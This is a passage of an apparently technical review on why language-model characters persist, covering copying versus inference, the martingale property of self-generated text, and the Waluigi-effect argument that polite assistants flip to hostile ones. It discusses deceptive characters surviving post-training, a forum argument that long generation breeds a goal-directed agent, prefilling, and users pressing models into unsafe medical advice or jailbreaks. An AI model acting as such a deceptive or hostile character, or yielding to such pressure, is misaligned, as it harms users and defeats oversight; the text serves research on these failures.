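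They then looked for the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using three characters: a psychopath, a science enthusiast and an agreeable person. Each prompt listed first-person statements by one of them and ended with a request for another. With no evidence, the weight on the psychopath was 0.33, an equal share among the three characters. It rose to 0.50 after 4 of his statements, 0.60 after 16, 0.73 after 64 and 0.95 after 128.

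The slow growth up to 64 statements looks like discounted evidence, but the jump at 128 is harder to interpret. The researchers built the character vectors from lists of exactly 128 statements, so the longest prompts may match the vectors partly because they are the same length as those lists. The weighted average also accounted for only 5% of the variation in the activations after 4 statements and 33% after 64, compared with 72% after 128. Each character had only three test sequences.

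Yan and colleagues also used the question-and-answer format of Bigelow and colleagues, which let them compare the internal weight with the model's answers. In Llama, the weight correlated at 0.92 with the log odds of the fitting answer. A high correlation is unsurprising because both quantities rise as examples accumulate, but a low one would have been strong evidence against a shared belief.

A further test mixed statements by the psychopath and the science enthusiast in lists of 32. The weight on the psychopath rose almost linearly with his share of the statements (correlation 0.985). A belief about which of the two is speaking need not change linearly. With an even prior and the discount from the worked example, 24 of his statements in a list of 32 would make him 94% likely to be the speaker, while a simple tally would give 75%. But if the evidence is so weak that even 32 statements leave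 real doubt, the two curves are hard to tell apart. The result is therefore compatible with either a belief about the speaker or a running average of the text. Yan and colleagues call their evidence from pretrained models observational because they altered the weights only in the small networks.

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) intervened on the flow of information in Gemma-2 2B during five tasks to study how the model combines examples. They found that lower layers represent each example in light of earlier ones, while higher layers pool the results. This would allow an example to count for less when it repeats an earlier one, although the experiments used tasks with examples and answers, not characters.

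### Inferring a speaker or copying a pattern

A network might also stay in character without inferring anything about the speaker. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit that can continue a pattern by copying. It is made of attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the circuit makes "bird" more likely after the next "apple". A simulated engineer who has said "you'll like it" once might say it again just because of this copying.

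*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) provides the strongest case for copying. It re-examines an experiment by Park and colleagues in which Llama-3.1-8B read a random walk across a four-by-four grid of unrelated words, so each word was a neighbour of the one before. After about a thousand words, the model gave roughly 90% of its probability to valid next words, and its activations for the 16 words had come to be arranged like the grid. Park and colleagues took this to mean that the model had learned a map and was using it.

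Arditi switched off induction heads, the heads most involved in copying. Removing the four strongest, out of 1,024 heads in all, cut accuracy from 90% to about 60%, and removing 32 cut it to about 40%. Removing 32 unrelated heads left it at about 85%. The map remained after the induction heads were removed, so having a map was not enough for good predictions. Arditi also produced a similar map from random vectors by adding to each the average of its neighbours. The same caution applies to the character vectors, because activations after 128 callous statements would carry traces of those statements whether or not the network used them to identify a speaker. Arditi limits the conclusion to the grid task, where copying is sufficient.

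Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and copying operate together. They mixed walks on the grid with walks on a ring of 16 words. When the mixture was even, the two shapes appeared in separate directions of the activations. They argue that pure copying would have blended the shapes. The network also needed more context for the grid than for the ring, consistent with a prior against complicated structures, since the grid takes more information to describe.

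The researchers' most striking test is less conclusive. They took the activations at the end of a grid walk and inserted them at the end of a ring walk. At a late layer, this transferred almost all of the preference for grid neighbours, including for transitions that never occurred in the ring walk. But the 1,400-word grid walk almost certainly contained those transitions, so the network could have copied them from it before the researchers moved the activations.

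Yan and colleagues' small networks provide cleaner evidence that two mechanisms can coexist. When training included many rare dice, the networks recognised the common dice but handled unfamiliar ones by using statistics of the current rolls. The two mechanisms used almost separate directions of the activations. Suppressing the task-vector directions removed all of the benefit of context for common dice but only 12% of it for new ones. Suppressing the other directions removed 4% of the benefit for common dice and 96% for new ones. Similarly, a language model may recognise a stock character, such as a surly engineer, from a few lines but have to piece together an eccentric with invented habits from the text.

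In the questionnaires, the models almost always gave the answer that fitted the character. Repeating one usual answer would have been right only half the time, because "yes" and "no" fitted equally often. But the models could have found a similar statement earlier in the context and copied the answer to that. Evidence from free text is ambiguous in the same way. When the default assistant in G.'s study read text written by another character, its surprise at each token started high and fell as the text went on. G. suggests that the assistant was updating towards another speaker, but repeated vocabulary would also make the text less surprising.

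Copying and inference need different remedies. Rewording a character's lines should weaken the character if it depends on copied phrases, but should have little effect if the network infers the character from the lines' meaning. The ferry scene suggests several ways to tell copying from inference.

| Change to the scene | Result that favours inference | Result that favours copying |
|---|---|---|
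| After rude remarks about waiting, the passenger asks whether the engineer enjoys staff parties | He becomes more likely to say no | His answer hardly changes |
| Equally rude lines in different words replace his earlier ones | The next reply is about as rude | Rudeness drops along with the old phrases |
| A courteous engineer quotes a colleague's insults | He stays courteous | He starts using the insults himself |
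| The experimenter switches off the induction heads | His temper still affects replies on new topics | The effect falls far more than with random heads switched off |

The question about staff parties is the most informative, provided that nothing similar appears earlier. A circuit that looks for a related exchange and copies its manner could handle new wording, but it would have nothing to copy on a subject the engineer has never discussed. A network that infers a speaker could instead use what pretraining taught it about surly men. It is quite possible that the engineer's temper would carry over to new subjects, but less strongly than to familiar ones. The difference would indicate how much of his persistence depends on copying.

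## Checking what a model's own words add to the evidence

It isn't obvious that lines drawn from the network's own predictions should count as evidence about the speaker. A random draw made the ferry engineer rude, and the draw contained no information about him that the network lacked. His rude line still shifts the belief about him, but such shifts should average zero over many runs, according to probability theory.

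### Why an ideal predictor favours no character

Suppose a text has one of two speakers, A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. On each turn, A says "x" 80% of the time and B says it 20% of the time. Otherwise they say "y". An ideal Bayesian predictor gives "x" a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.56, and sampling at temperature 1 produces "x" with that same probability.

If "x" comes out, the belief in A rises to 0.48/0.56, or 85.7%. If "y" comes out, it falls to 0.12/0.44, or 27.3%. The average over the two draws is

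0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.60

which is where the belief started. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is a martingale, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. The numbers make no difference, since for any character c the average over all possible lines x is

Σ P(x) P(c | x) = Σ P(c, x) = P(c)

In a single run, the belief that A is speaking does not stay at 60%, because each line changes it as long as any doubt remains. A martingale confined to the range from 0 to 1 must eventually settle, and this one can settle only at 0 or 1. About 60% of runs therefore finish close to certainty that A is speaking, and 40% close to certainty that B is. This means lock-in can happen without any goal. A first "x" raises the chance of a second one to 71%, and a first "y" lowers it to 36%, yet "x" still makes up 56% of second lines over all runs.

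An ideal predictor can therefore produce a positive S, but not a systematic gain for one character over many fresh runs. Someone who collects only transcripts in which a strange character took over will see that character gain in every one, because they have left out the runs in which it faded.

The result covers only text that the network generates. A user's lines can push the belief in the same direction in every run. The result also doesn't imply that rude lines stay equally common throughout a story, because quarrels in stories tend to escalate and a good predictor will reproduce that.

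The therapy interviews by Khadangi and colleagues come close to testing what a model's own words add to the evidence. An ideal predictor sampled at temperature 1 should produce as many themes on average whether or not its earlier answers are in the context, unless the earlier questions were themselves informative. The continuous interviews contained more themes than the reset ones. The earlier questions and the products' sampling settings may each explain some of the difference.

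### What the sampling temperature changes

At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the two probabilities and rescales them, so "x" comes out 61.8% of the time instead of 56%. The network updates as before, since its only input is the text. The expected belief in A after one line is 0.618 × 0.857 + 0.382 × 0.273, or about 63.4%, a gain of 3.4 points that comes from the temperature setting.

| Temperature | Chance that the first line is "x" | Expected belief in A after one line | Runs that end with A |
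|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.0% | 58.3% | 56% |
| 1 | 56.0% | 60.0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 61.8% | 63.4% | 65% |
| Always the likeliest line | 100% | 85.7% | 100% |

The example treats a line as a single choice, but real programs apply the temperature to every token, so the size of the effect in real text could be quite different.

A low temperature favours the most likely line, which may not come from the most likely character. Suppose the next speaker on the ferry is either a passenger (70% probability) or a parrot (30%). The passenger picks evenly among ten remarks, and the parrot knows only one, which the passenger never uses. Each of the passenger's remarks has a probability of 7% and the parrot's has 30%, so a program that always picks the most likely line will choose the parrot's. Low temperatures favour characters with a catchphrase for the same reason.

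In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) observed a related effect in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B. As the model continued passages of web text, they measured the entropy of its next-token predictions, which is higher when the probabilities are spread more evenly. At temperature 1 the entropy stayed roughly flat. At lower temperatures it fell as the text grew, and at a high temperature it rose. The fall in entropy confirms that the sampling temperature feeds back into the model's later predictions, but it doesn't show which speaker has gained.

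An investigator can remove this departure from the ideal by sampling at temperature 1. Other departures come from the network itself. If it gives rude lines slightly too much probability, it will write slightly more of them than human authors did and then treat them as evidence that the speaker is rude. Pretraining never penalised this loop, because the network's own predictions were not added to its context. As these errors compound, the text also becomes less like the training data, and the predictions become less reliable. Post-training deliberately departs from the ideal by raising the probability of replies that raters liked, and nothing in the procedure keeps the resulting predictions consistent with one another.

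### Tests on real networks

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran the first direct test of the martingale property. They explain the property with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a language model invents results for the other 50, the estimate of the drug's effect should not change on average, because nobody has examined any more patients.

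In their simplest experiment, the researchers gave models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 50 flips of a biased coin and had each model continue the sequence many times. They checked whether later flips had the same average as earlier ones, and compared any difference with the range an ideal Bayesian model would produce. When the models added 25 flips, most stayed within that range, although GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models added 100 flips.

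The property does not always hold for short texts. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on a continuation half as long as the data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short continuations of sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases.

Falck and colleagues give a simple reason for the effect of length. If a model has a small chance p of straying at each step, the chance that it has strayed at least once in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p at 1%, this is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They also suspect that post-training contributes, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse in the coin experiments than the largest GPT-3 model.

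*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test with more ordinary questions. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context, and recorded the exact probability of each option before every answer. Averaged over many runs, the probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off. The drift mostly disappeared when the researchers began the list with five answers the model had given in separate conversations.

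Kim and colleagues call this self-stabilisation, and note that a steady average is necessary for a martingale but doesn't prove one. Levelling off also didn't reverse earlier changes, so an option that gained during the first five answers kept its gain. If characters behave similarly, an unearned advantage would arise in the first few lines, and a test that starts at line ten would miss it.

Neither experiment establishes which way a character would drift. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, come closer to this by asking whether a model's starting opinion predicts how the opinion will change. They had models reason about forecasting questions, contested value judgements and the acceptance of academic papers. A judge model scored the belief expressed at the beginning and at the end from 0 to 1, and the researchers fitted the line

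change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

M is zero for an ideal reasoner. If M were 0.1, a model that started at 0.8 would shift 0.03 further in favour than one that started at 0.5. M was positive across most models, prompts and subjects, so opinions tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On forecasting questions, higher M went with less accurate answers.

Random error in the judge's first score can't explain this, because it would push M below zero. A change of tone could, because if models open with hedged statements and close with firm ones, a judge that scores expressed confidence will rate the belief as stronger even when the opinion is the same. The direction of the result is still informative, since a low temperature has the same effect in the example. At a temperature of 0.5, a character who starts at 60% gains 3.4 points, and one who starts at 40%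 loses 3.4. Anything that sharpens a network's predictions will tend to help the character that is already ahead.

To run the test on a character, an investigator can start 200 fresh conversations from the same opening, sample at temperature 1 with no user taking part, and have a blind judge score whether lines 1, 5, 20 and 50 are in character. The share of lines in character at each point has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If the share stays flat, accumulating evidence may be the full explanation. If it climbs, the investigator still needs to rule out a similar rise in human-written scenes with the same opening.

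### When a model's choices mislead it

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a belief can pass the martingale test and still be wrong. In its example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A network that learns from records of the expert's choices, but never sees what the expert knew, learns that whichever box gets opened contains the prize. When the network has to choose, it picks a box at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts the prize with certainty, but half the time the box holds the frog. The belief is still a martingale, because the probability assigned to each box starts at 50%, then rises to 100% in half of the runs and falls to 0% in the other half.

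The correction is to treat the network's own action as an intervention, which causal theory writes as do(a). Let θ stand for the position of the prize, a for the action and o for what happens next. The two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) disappears from the second line because an action that the network took without access to θ is not evidence about θ, though the action's result is.

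A gambling example shows how badly the extra factor can mislead an imitator. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best machine on 60% of rounds and each of the others on 10%. An imitator that mistakes its own choice for the expert's multiplies the odds that the chosen machine is the best one, rather than any particular other, by six. A loss divides those odds by only three, so they still double when the imitator loses. In one of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues report, the imitator played a bad machine on 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. A second run ended on another bad machine, and the third found the best one. All three runs with the correction settled on the best machine.

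Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a language model that lacks the information to identify a paper's author. It outputs "Maxwell" as a guess, then treats that guess as the statement of somebody who knew and generates text defending it.

Unlike the prize or the author's name, the ferry engineer's temper exists only in the text, so his rude line makes him surly rather than misleading the network about him. If the network applied the correction here, it would choose his temper again for every line, and he would be vicious in some and gracious in others. Keeping a character consistent requires the same inference that ruins the gambler.

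The inference becomes a mistake when a character's lines imply something about the world outside the text. Suppose an assistant happens to give a wary answer, the kind people give to hostile strangers. Once that answer is part of the network's input, the network may treat the wariness as a sign that the user is hostile, and the next answer will be even warier. Ortega and colleagues count a person's intentions and emotional state among the hidden facts that can mislead a model in this way. They add that the error is small when the outside text is informative, so long messages from the user give some protection.

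Teaching a network the correction is harder than writing it down. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the network act first, then having an expert who knows the hidden fact reveal what the right action would have been. Training raises the probability of the expert's action. Recorded demonstrations are not enough because they don't include the expert's response to situations that only the network got into.

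Douglas and colleagues argue that repeatedly training a model on its own output can solve the first problem without an expert. They also describe a second problem, concerning the player's future moves. In their card game, three diamonds in a row always win, and any sequence that begins with a heart wins half the time. Only a third of winning random players began with a diamond, because most players who begin that way fail to complete the sequence. A model that imitates the winners therefore begins with a diamond a third of the time, even though it would always complete the sequence. If the model learns from its own wins, it begins with a diamond 50% of the time after one round of training, 67% after two and 80% after three.

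This matters for the goal explanation because a model that has learned from its own output can learn to choose a line based on what it will write later, which pretraining gave it no reason to do. In the card game, however, training rewards winning, so it would favor a character's survival only if survival were rewarded separately or helped the model win.

### Repetition as the simplest case

Generated text can keep a pattern going without any character in it. Suppose one text in a thousand is a refrain that repeats its sentence 90% of the time, and other texts repeat a sentence 1% of the time. After one accidental repeat, an ideal predictor gives another repeat a probability of about 8%. After two repeats the probability is 80%, so two unlikely draws are enough to turn an ordinary text into a refrain. After three it is 90%.

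At temperature 1, such a loop lasts about ten more rounds on average, and over many runs refrains are no more common in the predictor's output than in its training data. A program that always picks the most likely line never leaves the loop, because that line is always the repeat. Copying circuits like those Olsson and colleagues described could make the probability of a repeat rise faster than this, without any inference about what sort of text it is.

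Reasoning models write at length before they answer, without interruption from a user, so a loop is more likely to form. But the extra text can also break a pattern. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, models that reasoned first were largely unaffected by their earlier mistakes.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested how easily one sentence can redirect a model's reasoning. At 240 points in the reasoning, the experimenters inserted a remark that began "Wait, I should double-check this" and then asserted that the model's second choice of action was correct. The remark shifted probability towards that action, and control sentences indicated that the effect came from its content, not just the extra text. Later in the reasoning, the effect tended to be weaker (correlation with position −0.44) and confidence in the leading action higher (0.54). Self-reinforcement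 would produce this pattern, but so would sound reasoning, since a model that has worked out the answer should resist an unsupported assertion.

### Whether a model can tell its own words from inserted ones

The causal correction depends on knowing which words the network generated. Chat formatting marks the assistant's turns, but a developer or an attacker can write anything in them, which is called prefilling.

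Post-trained models respond differently to their own text. G. and Lindsey had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured each model's next-token entropy on all the answers. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama did not show this effect. Among chat models, the effect was close to zero at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

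In checkpoints of one model, OLMo-3 32B, the difference was absent from the base model and appeared after fine-tuning on example replies, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on pairs of better and worse replies extended it to other positions, and reinforcement learning made it larger. The first two methods use fixed text rather than the model's fresh output, so this kind of recognition doesn't require practice with the consequences of its own words and is therefore weak evidence for the goal explanation.

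The chat model could also identify inserted text when asked. G. and Lindsey told it to "think of a food" and began its reply with "Haggis is". Its later predictions were less certain than when the user had asked for haggis. They then asked it whether someone else had written the start of its answer. In five subject areas where short insertions reliably triggered detection, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When they replaced the model's stored activations for the vague request with those for a request about haggis or the matching topic, the probability dropped below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The model's answer evidently depends on whether the reply fits what the stored request would have led to.

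The network still has no record of who typed what. It can recognize inserted lines only because people tend to insert lines that it would rarely have written.

Judgements made after the fact show that the recognition is loose. When G. showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct short news summaries, it gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 to having written its own and close to zero to having written human ones. It also attributed to itself summaries by its base version and those it had written as a librarian (0.89), but not those it had written as a pirate (0.05). When playing the pirate, it gave a probability of 0.97 to having written the dragon's text, but when playing the dragon, it gave only 0.30 to having written the pirate's. It seems to recognise a manner of writing that suits its current character.

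The model also adapts quickly to an unfamiliar character. G. had it answer a question about the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, then fed each reply back under a plain assistant prompt. Surprise, which is higher for less probable tokens, averaged two to three times as much over the first 20 tokens as under the character's own prompt. By token 80 the gap had narrowed considerably. These are running averages that include the high-surprise opening, so surprise at token 80 itself must have been lower than the average shows. A paragraph of pirate talk seems to make more pirate talk much less surprising, though the exact pace is uncertain because G. tested only one reply per character.

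The neutral replacement lines used to measure S should come from the same model, because lines written by the investigator would make the network less certain for reasons unrelated to the character.

Recognition may also strengthen self-continuation. G. and Lindsey found that in chat format, entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected, while outside chat format it hardly changed. They suggest a cascade in which unsurprising text narrows the model's predictions and narrower predictions produce less surprising text, which would act much like a lower temperature. The reduction was strongest when the default assistant read its own words, so the effect probably helps the assistant more than other characters.

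### Whether long generation favours agent-like characters

The forum post *A smart enough LLM might be deadly simply if you run it* argues that, over a long enough text, something like natural selection would turn a simulated cast of helpful scientists into a single powerful agent. On this account, a capable network imagines many possible speakers at each step and divides limited processing among them. Some are slightly more goal-directed and more aware that they are in generated text. If such a speaker influences the next word in a way that leads the network to imagine similar speakers afterwards, that kind of speaker becomes more prominent. One commenter read this as an extension of the Waluigi argument, which says that a helpful character tends to flip into a hostile one.

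The post's author concedes that an ideal predictor would not have this problem in the same form, in effect because of the martingale argument. The post's argument therefore rests on systematic errors that accumulate. In the comments, the author imagines a model that mentions green objects slightly too often. From its own text, the model might infer either that the writer has used enough green or that the writer loves green. The error grows only if the model makes the second inference.

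Real networks fail the martingale test, so they certainly make errors of some sort. But the argument holds only if those errors favour agents in particular, and the tests give no evidence that they do. The drift that Kim and colleagues measured stopped after about five answers, and the entrenchment that He and colleagues report favours whichever opinion is already ahead.

Lock-in is a further obstacle. In the example with A and B, once B is almost certainly the speaker, B's own lines lower the log odds of A by 0.83 per turn on average. An error that added 0.01 per turn in A's favour would make no difference. A slight bias can decide the outcome only while the speaker is still in doubt, or between characters whose lines are nearly alike. The post's account avoids this obstacle because its characters change a little at every step instead of being replaced. A scientist could gradually become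 more calculating, with each line consistent with the one before. This version of the argument is coherent, but it requires the small changes to keep going in one direction over thousands of lines.

Another commenter thinks the danger is real but mostly beside the point, since people will deliberately run such models as agents long before anyone creates one by accident. The post's author says they are not very confident in the argument and offers no experiment. A fairly easy one would be to have a base model continue a neutral scene many times at temperature 1, and have a blind judge rate how goal-directed the speakers are after 10, 100 and 1,000 lines. Rating human-written fiction of the same kind would show how much of any increase is typical of the genre. If prediction errors caused the rest, it should be smaller in models that predict text better, whereas the post's author expects the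 danger to grow with capability.

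## Predicting which character takes over: the Waluigi argument

According to the Waluigi argument, a polite character in a long conversation will eventually give way to a hostile one, and the hostile one will stay. Cleo Nardo made this argument in March 2023 in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. The explainer *What is the Waluigi Effect?* traces the name to Nintendo's video games, in which Waluigi is the evil twin of the friendly Luigi.

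In Nardo's example prompt, Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants, and Bob agrees that they are terrible. A reader who found this on the first page of a novel might guess that Bob lives under a tyranny and secretly loves croissants. A network trained on novels should also give this possibility some probability, so its mixture of speakers includes a rebel who is only pretending to agree. Nardo adds that once a prompt has described a character in detail, the opposite character takes little extra description, because each trait only has to be reversed.

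These points support a fairly modest claim that building a character with some trait makes a character with the opposite trait easier to elicit. Even then, it may be unclear which character is the opposite. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a 2023 reply, lists a Satanist preacher, an atheist, a nihilist and a scientist among the possible opposites of a Christian preacher.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a version of the modest claim. They treat a model's predictions as a weighted product of simpler distributions, then increase the weight of a friendly one while keeping the overall predictions close to the original. Unless other friendly components lose weight, an opposed one must gain some to compensate. This result depends mainly on the requirement to stay close, which also means that the model's overall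 behaviour hardly changes. Lee and colleagues did not test any model, and they caution that the components need not correspond to recognisable characters.

### The premises of a takeover

Nardo calls the takeover itself a tentative conjecture. It rests on four premises:

1. The text so far fits both a polite character and a hostile one who is acting politely for now.
2. The hostile character can say anything the polite one would, so no polite line rules him out.
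3. The polite character never says anything hostile, so one hostile line rules him out permanently.
4. At every turn there is a real chance that the next line will be hostile.

If all four are true, the text can turn hostile but can never turn polite again. In Markov chain theory, an "absorbing" state is one that a process can enter but not leave.

Nardo expects post-training to leave the hostile character in the mixture, because a deceptive character behaves well while raters are watching and so earns the same reward as a sincere one. One commenter replied that, by the same reasoning, post-training would also preserve a character who behaves well and then starts ranting about toaster ovens. If two characters behave identically throughout training, the reward provides no basis for strengthening one over the other.

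The argument also depends on the word "never" in the third premise, because polite lines can undo the effect of a hostile one if the polite character is occasionally hostile. Suppose the hostile character has a prior probability of 10% and is polite in 90% of his lines. If the polite character is never hostile, a single hostile line proves that the hostile character is speaking. If the polite character is hostile once in 1,000 lines, a hostile line raises the probability of the hostile character to 92%, and 44 polite lines afterwards bring it back to 10%. Nardo relates the difference between the two characters to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the average amount that a line adds to the log odds in favour of whoever is really speaking. In this example, the average is 0.37 when the hostile character is speaking and 0.10 when the polite one is, so evidence does build up faster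 for the hostile character.

### Why an ideal predictor does not collapse

Commenters objected that a chance of hostility at every turn doesn't make hostility certain in the end. Take the same two characters, and let the polite one never be hostile, as Nardo assumes. The first line is hostile with probability 10% × 10%, or 1%. If that chance stayed the same, at least one of 100 lines would be hostile in 63% of runs. But every polite line is evidence for the polite character, so the chance falls. After 20 polite turns, the probability of the hostile character is

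0.1 × 0.9²⁰ / (0.1 × 0.9²⁰ + 0.9) ≈ 1.3%

and the chance that the next line is hostile is only 0.13%. However long the text runs, a hostile line can appear in at most 10% of runs, because only the hostile character produces such lines and he is the speaker in 10% of them. This is what the martingale result would lead one to expect.

Nardo's conclusion requires the chance of a takeover at each turn to stop falling. *TRACE* (2026), an analysis of unsafe replies in long conversations, makes a similar assumption for its corresponding result: the chance of failure at the next turn stays above a fixed minimum as long as no failure has occurred yet. For an ideal predictor choosing between these two characters, the chance has no such minimum.

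The 10% limit depends on the network assigning 90% probability to a character who stays polite forever. One commenter doubted that a network's predictions should include such a character, and human writing has plenty of people who eventually lose their temper. If every candidate has some chance of turning hostile, the limit disappears. But people in human writing also calm down, so anyone who rejects the limit for this reason must also allow for hostile characters becoming polite again.

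### What a finite context forgets

Nardo conceded that the commenters might be right about the mathematics. Other commenters then defended the conclusion by pointing out that a network's context holds only a limited amount of text, so old polite lines drop out and the evidence for the polite character stops growing. Nardo agreed that this favours hostile characters, because a short text is enough to reveal one. With the numbers above, the chance of a hostile line stops falling once the context is full, and the average wait for one depends heavily on the context's length.

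| Turns that fit in the context | Lowest probability of the hostile character | Average wait for a hostile line, once the context is full |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 270 turns |
| 20 | 1.3% | 750 turns |
| 50 | 0.06% | 17,000 turns |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 3.4 million turns |

Forgetting can therefore make a hostile line inevitable in principle, but it is a poor explanation for a chatbot that becomes hostile within a few dozen turns. One commenter made this point about GPT-3. Another, who had never seen a quick takeover, suspected that the published examples were cherry-picked.

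Hostile lines also drop out of the network's context. If the hostile character is still polite 90% of the time after revealing himself, he will eventually produce 20 polite lines in a row, which takes about 72 turns on average. A network with a 20-turn context then has only polite lines to go on and again gives the polite character a far higher probability. Over a very long text, a hostile line is in the context about 9% of the time, and the average probability of the hostile character is 10%, exactly the prior. A short context makes the text switch back and forth between the characters without favouring either.

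The commenter who gave the clearest version of the reply could get a permanent takeover only by assuming that a hostile character stops pretending once he has revealed himself and is hostile in every later line. That assumption is plausible for a villain in a thriller but less so for Bing's chatbot, since Nardo's own explanation of the imbalance is that rude people are sometimes polite.

Real networks may also lose evidence from polite lines because they seem to discount repetition. Suppose the weight of polite lines grows with the square root of their number, as in the earlier example with α = 0.5, and the network still assigns the hostile character a 10% chance of being hostile in each line. The chance of a hostile line within 100 turns then rises from just under 10% to about 42%, even with unlimited context. Discounting seems to support Nardo's fourth premise better than finite context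 does, but nobody appears to have measured how networks discount politeness.

### States that a conversation can leave

Nardo also withdrew the claim that takeovers are inevitable, because text can fall into other states that it hardly ever leaves, such as repeating one word endlessly. The word "hardly" matters a great deal. Suppose a polite conversation has a 1% chance per turn of becoming hostile. If the change is irreversible, every conversation eventually ends up hostile. If a hostile conversation has a 5% chance per turn of becoming polite again, the long-run share of hostile turns is

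0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 17%

The chance of at least one hostile turn in the first 100 is 63% in both cases, so you can't distinguish them by counting the conversations that ever turned hostile.

It makes sense to treat some kinds of harm as irreversible. *SafetyDrift* (2026) models AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools, and in its 285 training records no agent left the "violated" state. But the paper assumes that data exposure can only increase, since an agent can't take back a leaked password, whereas a character's manner can change back.

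Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove that a network with a finite context settles into one long-run distribution, whatever the prompt. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) contains a similar result for simpler models that see only the last few tokens, provided that any context can eventually lead to any other. A hostile character therefore can't be strictly absorbing if a return to polite text is always possible, but the wait might be longer than any real conversation. In an example from Zekri and colleagues, a tiny network that reads three binary digits at a time reached its long-run distribution after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2, but had not reached it after a million steps at temperature 0.2.

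This mathematics does not make a hostile character harder to leave than a polite one. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives theoretical conditions under which training makes refusal nearly absorbing. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) notes that conversations typically start from the default assistant. If they also tend to return to it, the helpful character prevails.

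### How often models flip and recover

Nardo's evidence that the switch is permanent was a collection of Bing conversations in which the chatbot became rude and never switched back. This collection can't be used to estimate how often the chatbot would switch back, because people collected the conversations for their misbehavior, and a user who has just been threatened may not stay for another 50 turns.

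The best two-way figures come from medical conversations. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 500 scenarios in which a user with a serious condition says they plan to treat it without a doctor. The user asks for medication advice, then asks twice more in different words. A judge model labelled each reply safe, unsafe or in between, counting a reply as unsafe if it gave advice the user could act on. The judge agreed with two physicians on 94% of the replies they checked.

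| Step | Safe replies followed by an unsafe one | Unsafe replies followed by a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| First reply to second | 53.7% | 7.7% |
| Second reply to third | 12.1% | 19.6% |

The first row looks like Nardo's asymmetry, and the second reverses it. If each row's rates held indefinitely, and ignoring the in-between replies, the long-run share of unsafe replies would be 87% by the first row and 38% by the second. A constant-rate chain like this would be badly misleading for the medical conversations, though it can work well in other settings. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), one came within 0.4% of GPT-4.1-nano's actual accuracy on the tenth turn of a maths test.

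The commenters' objection predicts the drop from 53.7% to 12.1%, since a model that has already given two safe replies is more likely to give a third. Differences in safety between models can't fully explain the drop, because it occurs in all eight. Differences between scenarios or in the wording of the requests could still produce it. Asking what other people take drew an unsafe second reply in 80% of conversations that had begun safely, compared with only 22% for asking about pharmacies.

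Recovery also depended on what came before the unsafe reply. Models gave a safe third reply in 26% of conversations that had gone from safe to unsafe, but in only 9% of those that had been unsafe twice. If one unsafe reply had permanently ruled out the safe character, the earlier safe reply should have made no difference. Here too, the gap may arise because some scenarios are harder than others. Recovery from an unsafe second reply ranged from about 4% for Llama 4 Maverick to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

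Longer conversations show recoveries too. In *Learning from Mistakes* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), students tried to break the safety training of Minerva, a 7-billion-parameter model. Of 597 conversations, 202 became unsafe, and in 87 of those the model later gave a safe reply. Lapses lasted about two turns on average, not counting those that never ended, and many of the recoveries were temporary. The students usually moved on once an attack had worked, so some conversations ended before the model could recover. The automatic labels agreed with human judgements of whole conversations only 77% of the time, so the exact counts deserve little weight.

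The data support the premise that a well-behaved model can switch abruptly, at least when users keep pressing, but count against the premise that the switch is permanent. Neither study tests the premise that a hostile character was posing as the polite one. An assistant that names an antibiotic when asked a third time is hardly hostile, and may be the same helpful character giving in.

A direct test would use a character who is actually hostile, with sampling at temperature 1 and the same neutral user lines in every run. It would measure the chance of a hostile line after 1, 5, 20 and 80 polite ones. If that chance keeps falling towards zero, the objection holds. If it levels off, the reply meets its minimum requirement. The investigator would then insert a hostile line into the same polite conversations and count how many are polite again 5, 20 and 80 turns later. If hostile conversations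 turn polite at a higher rate per turn than polite ones turn hostile, the hostile character will speak in fewer than half of the turns in the long run, even if polite conversations often turn hostile.

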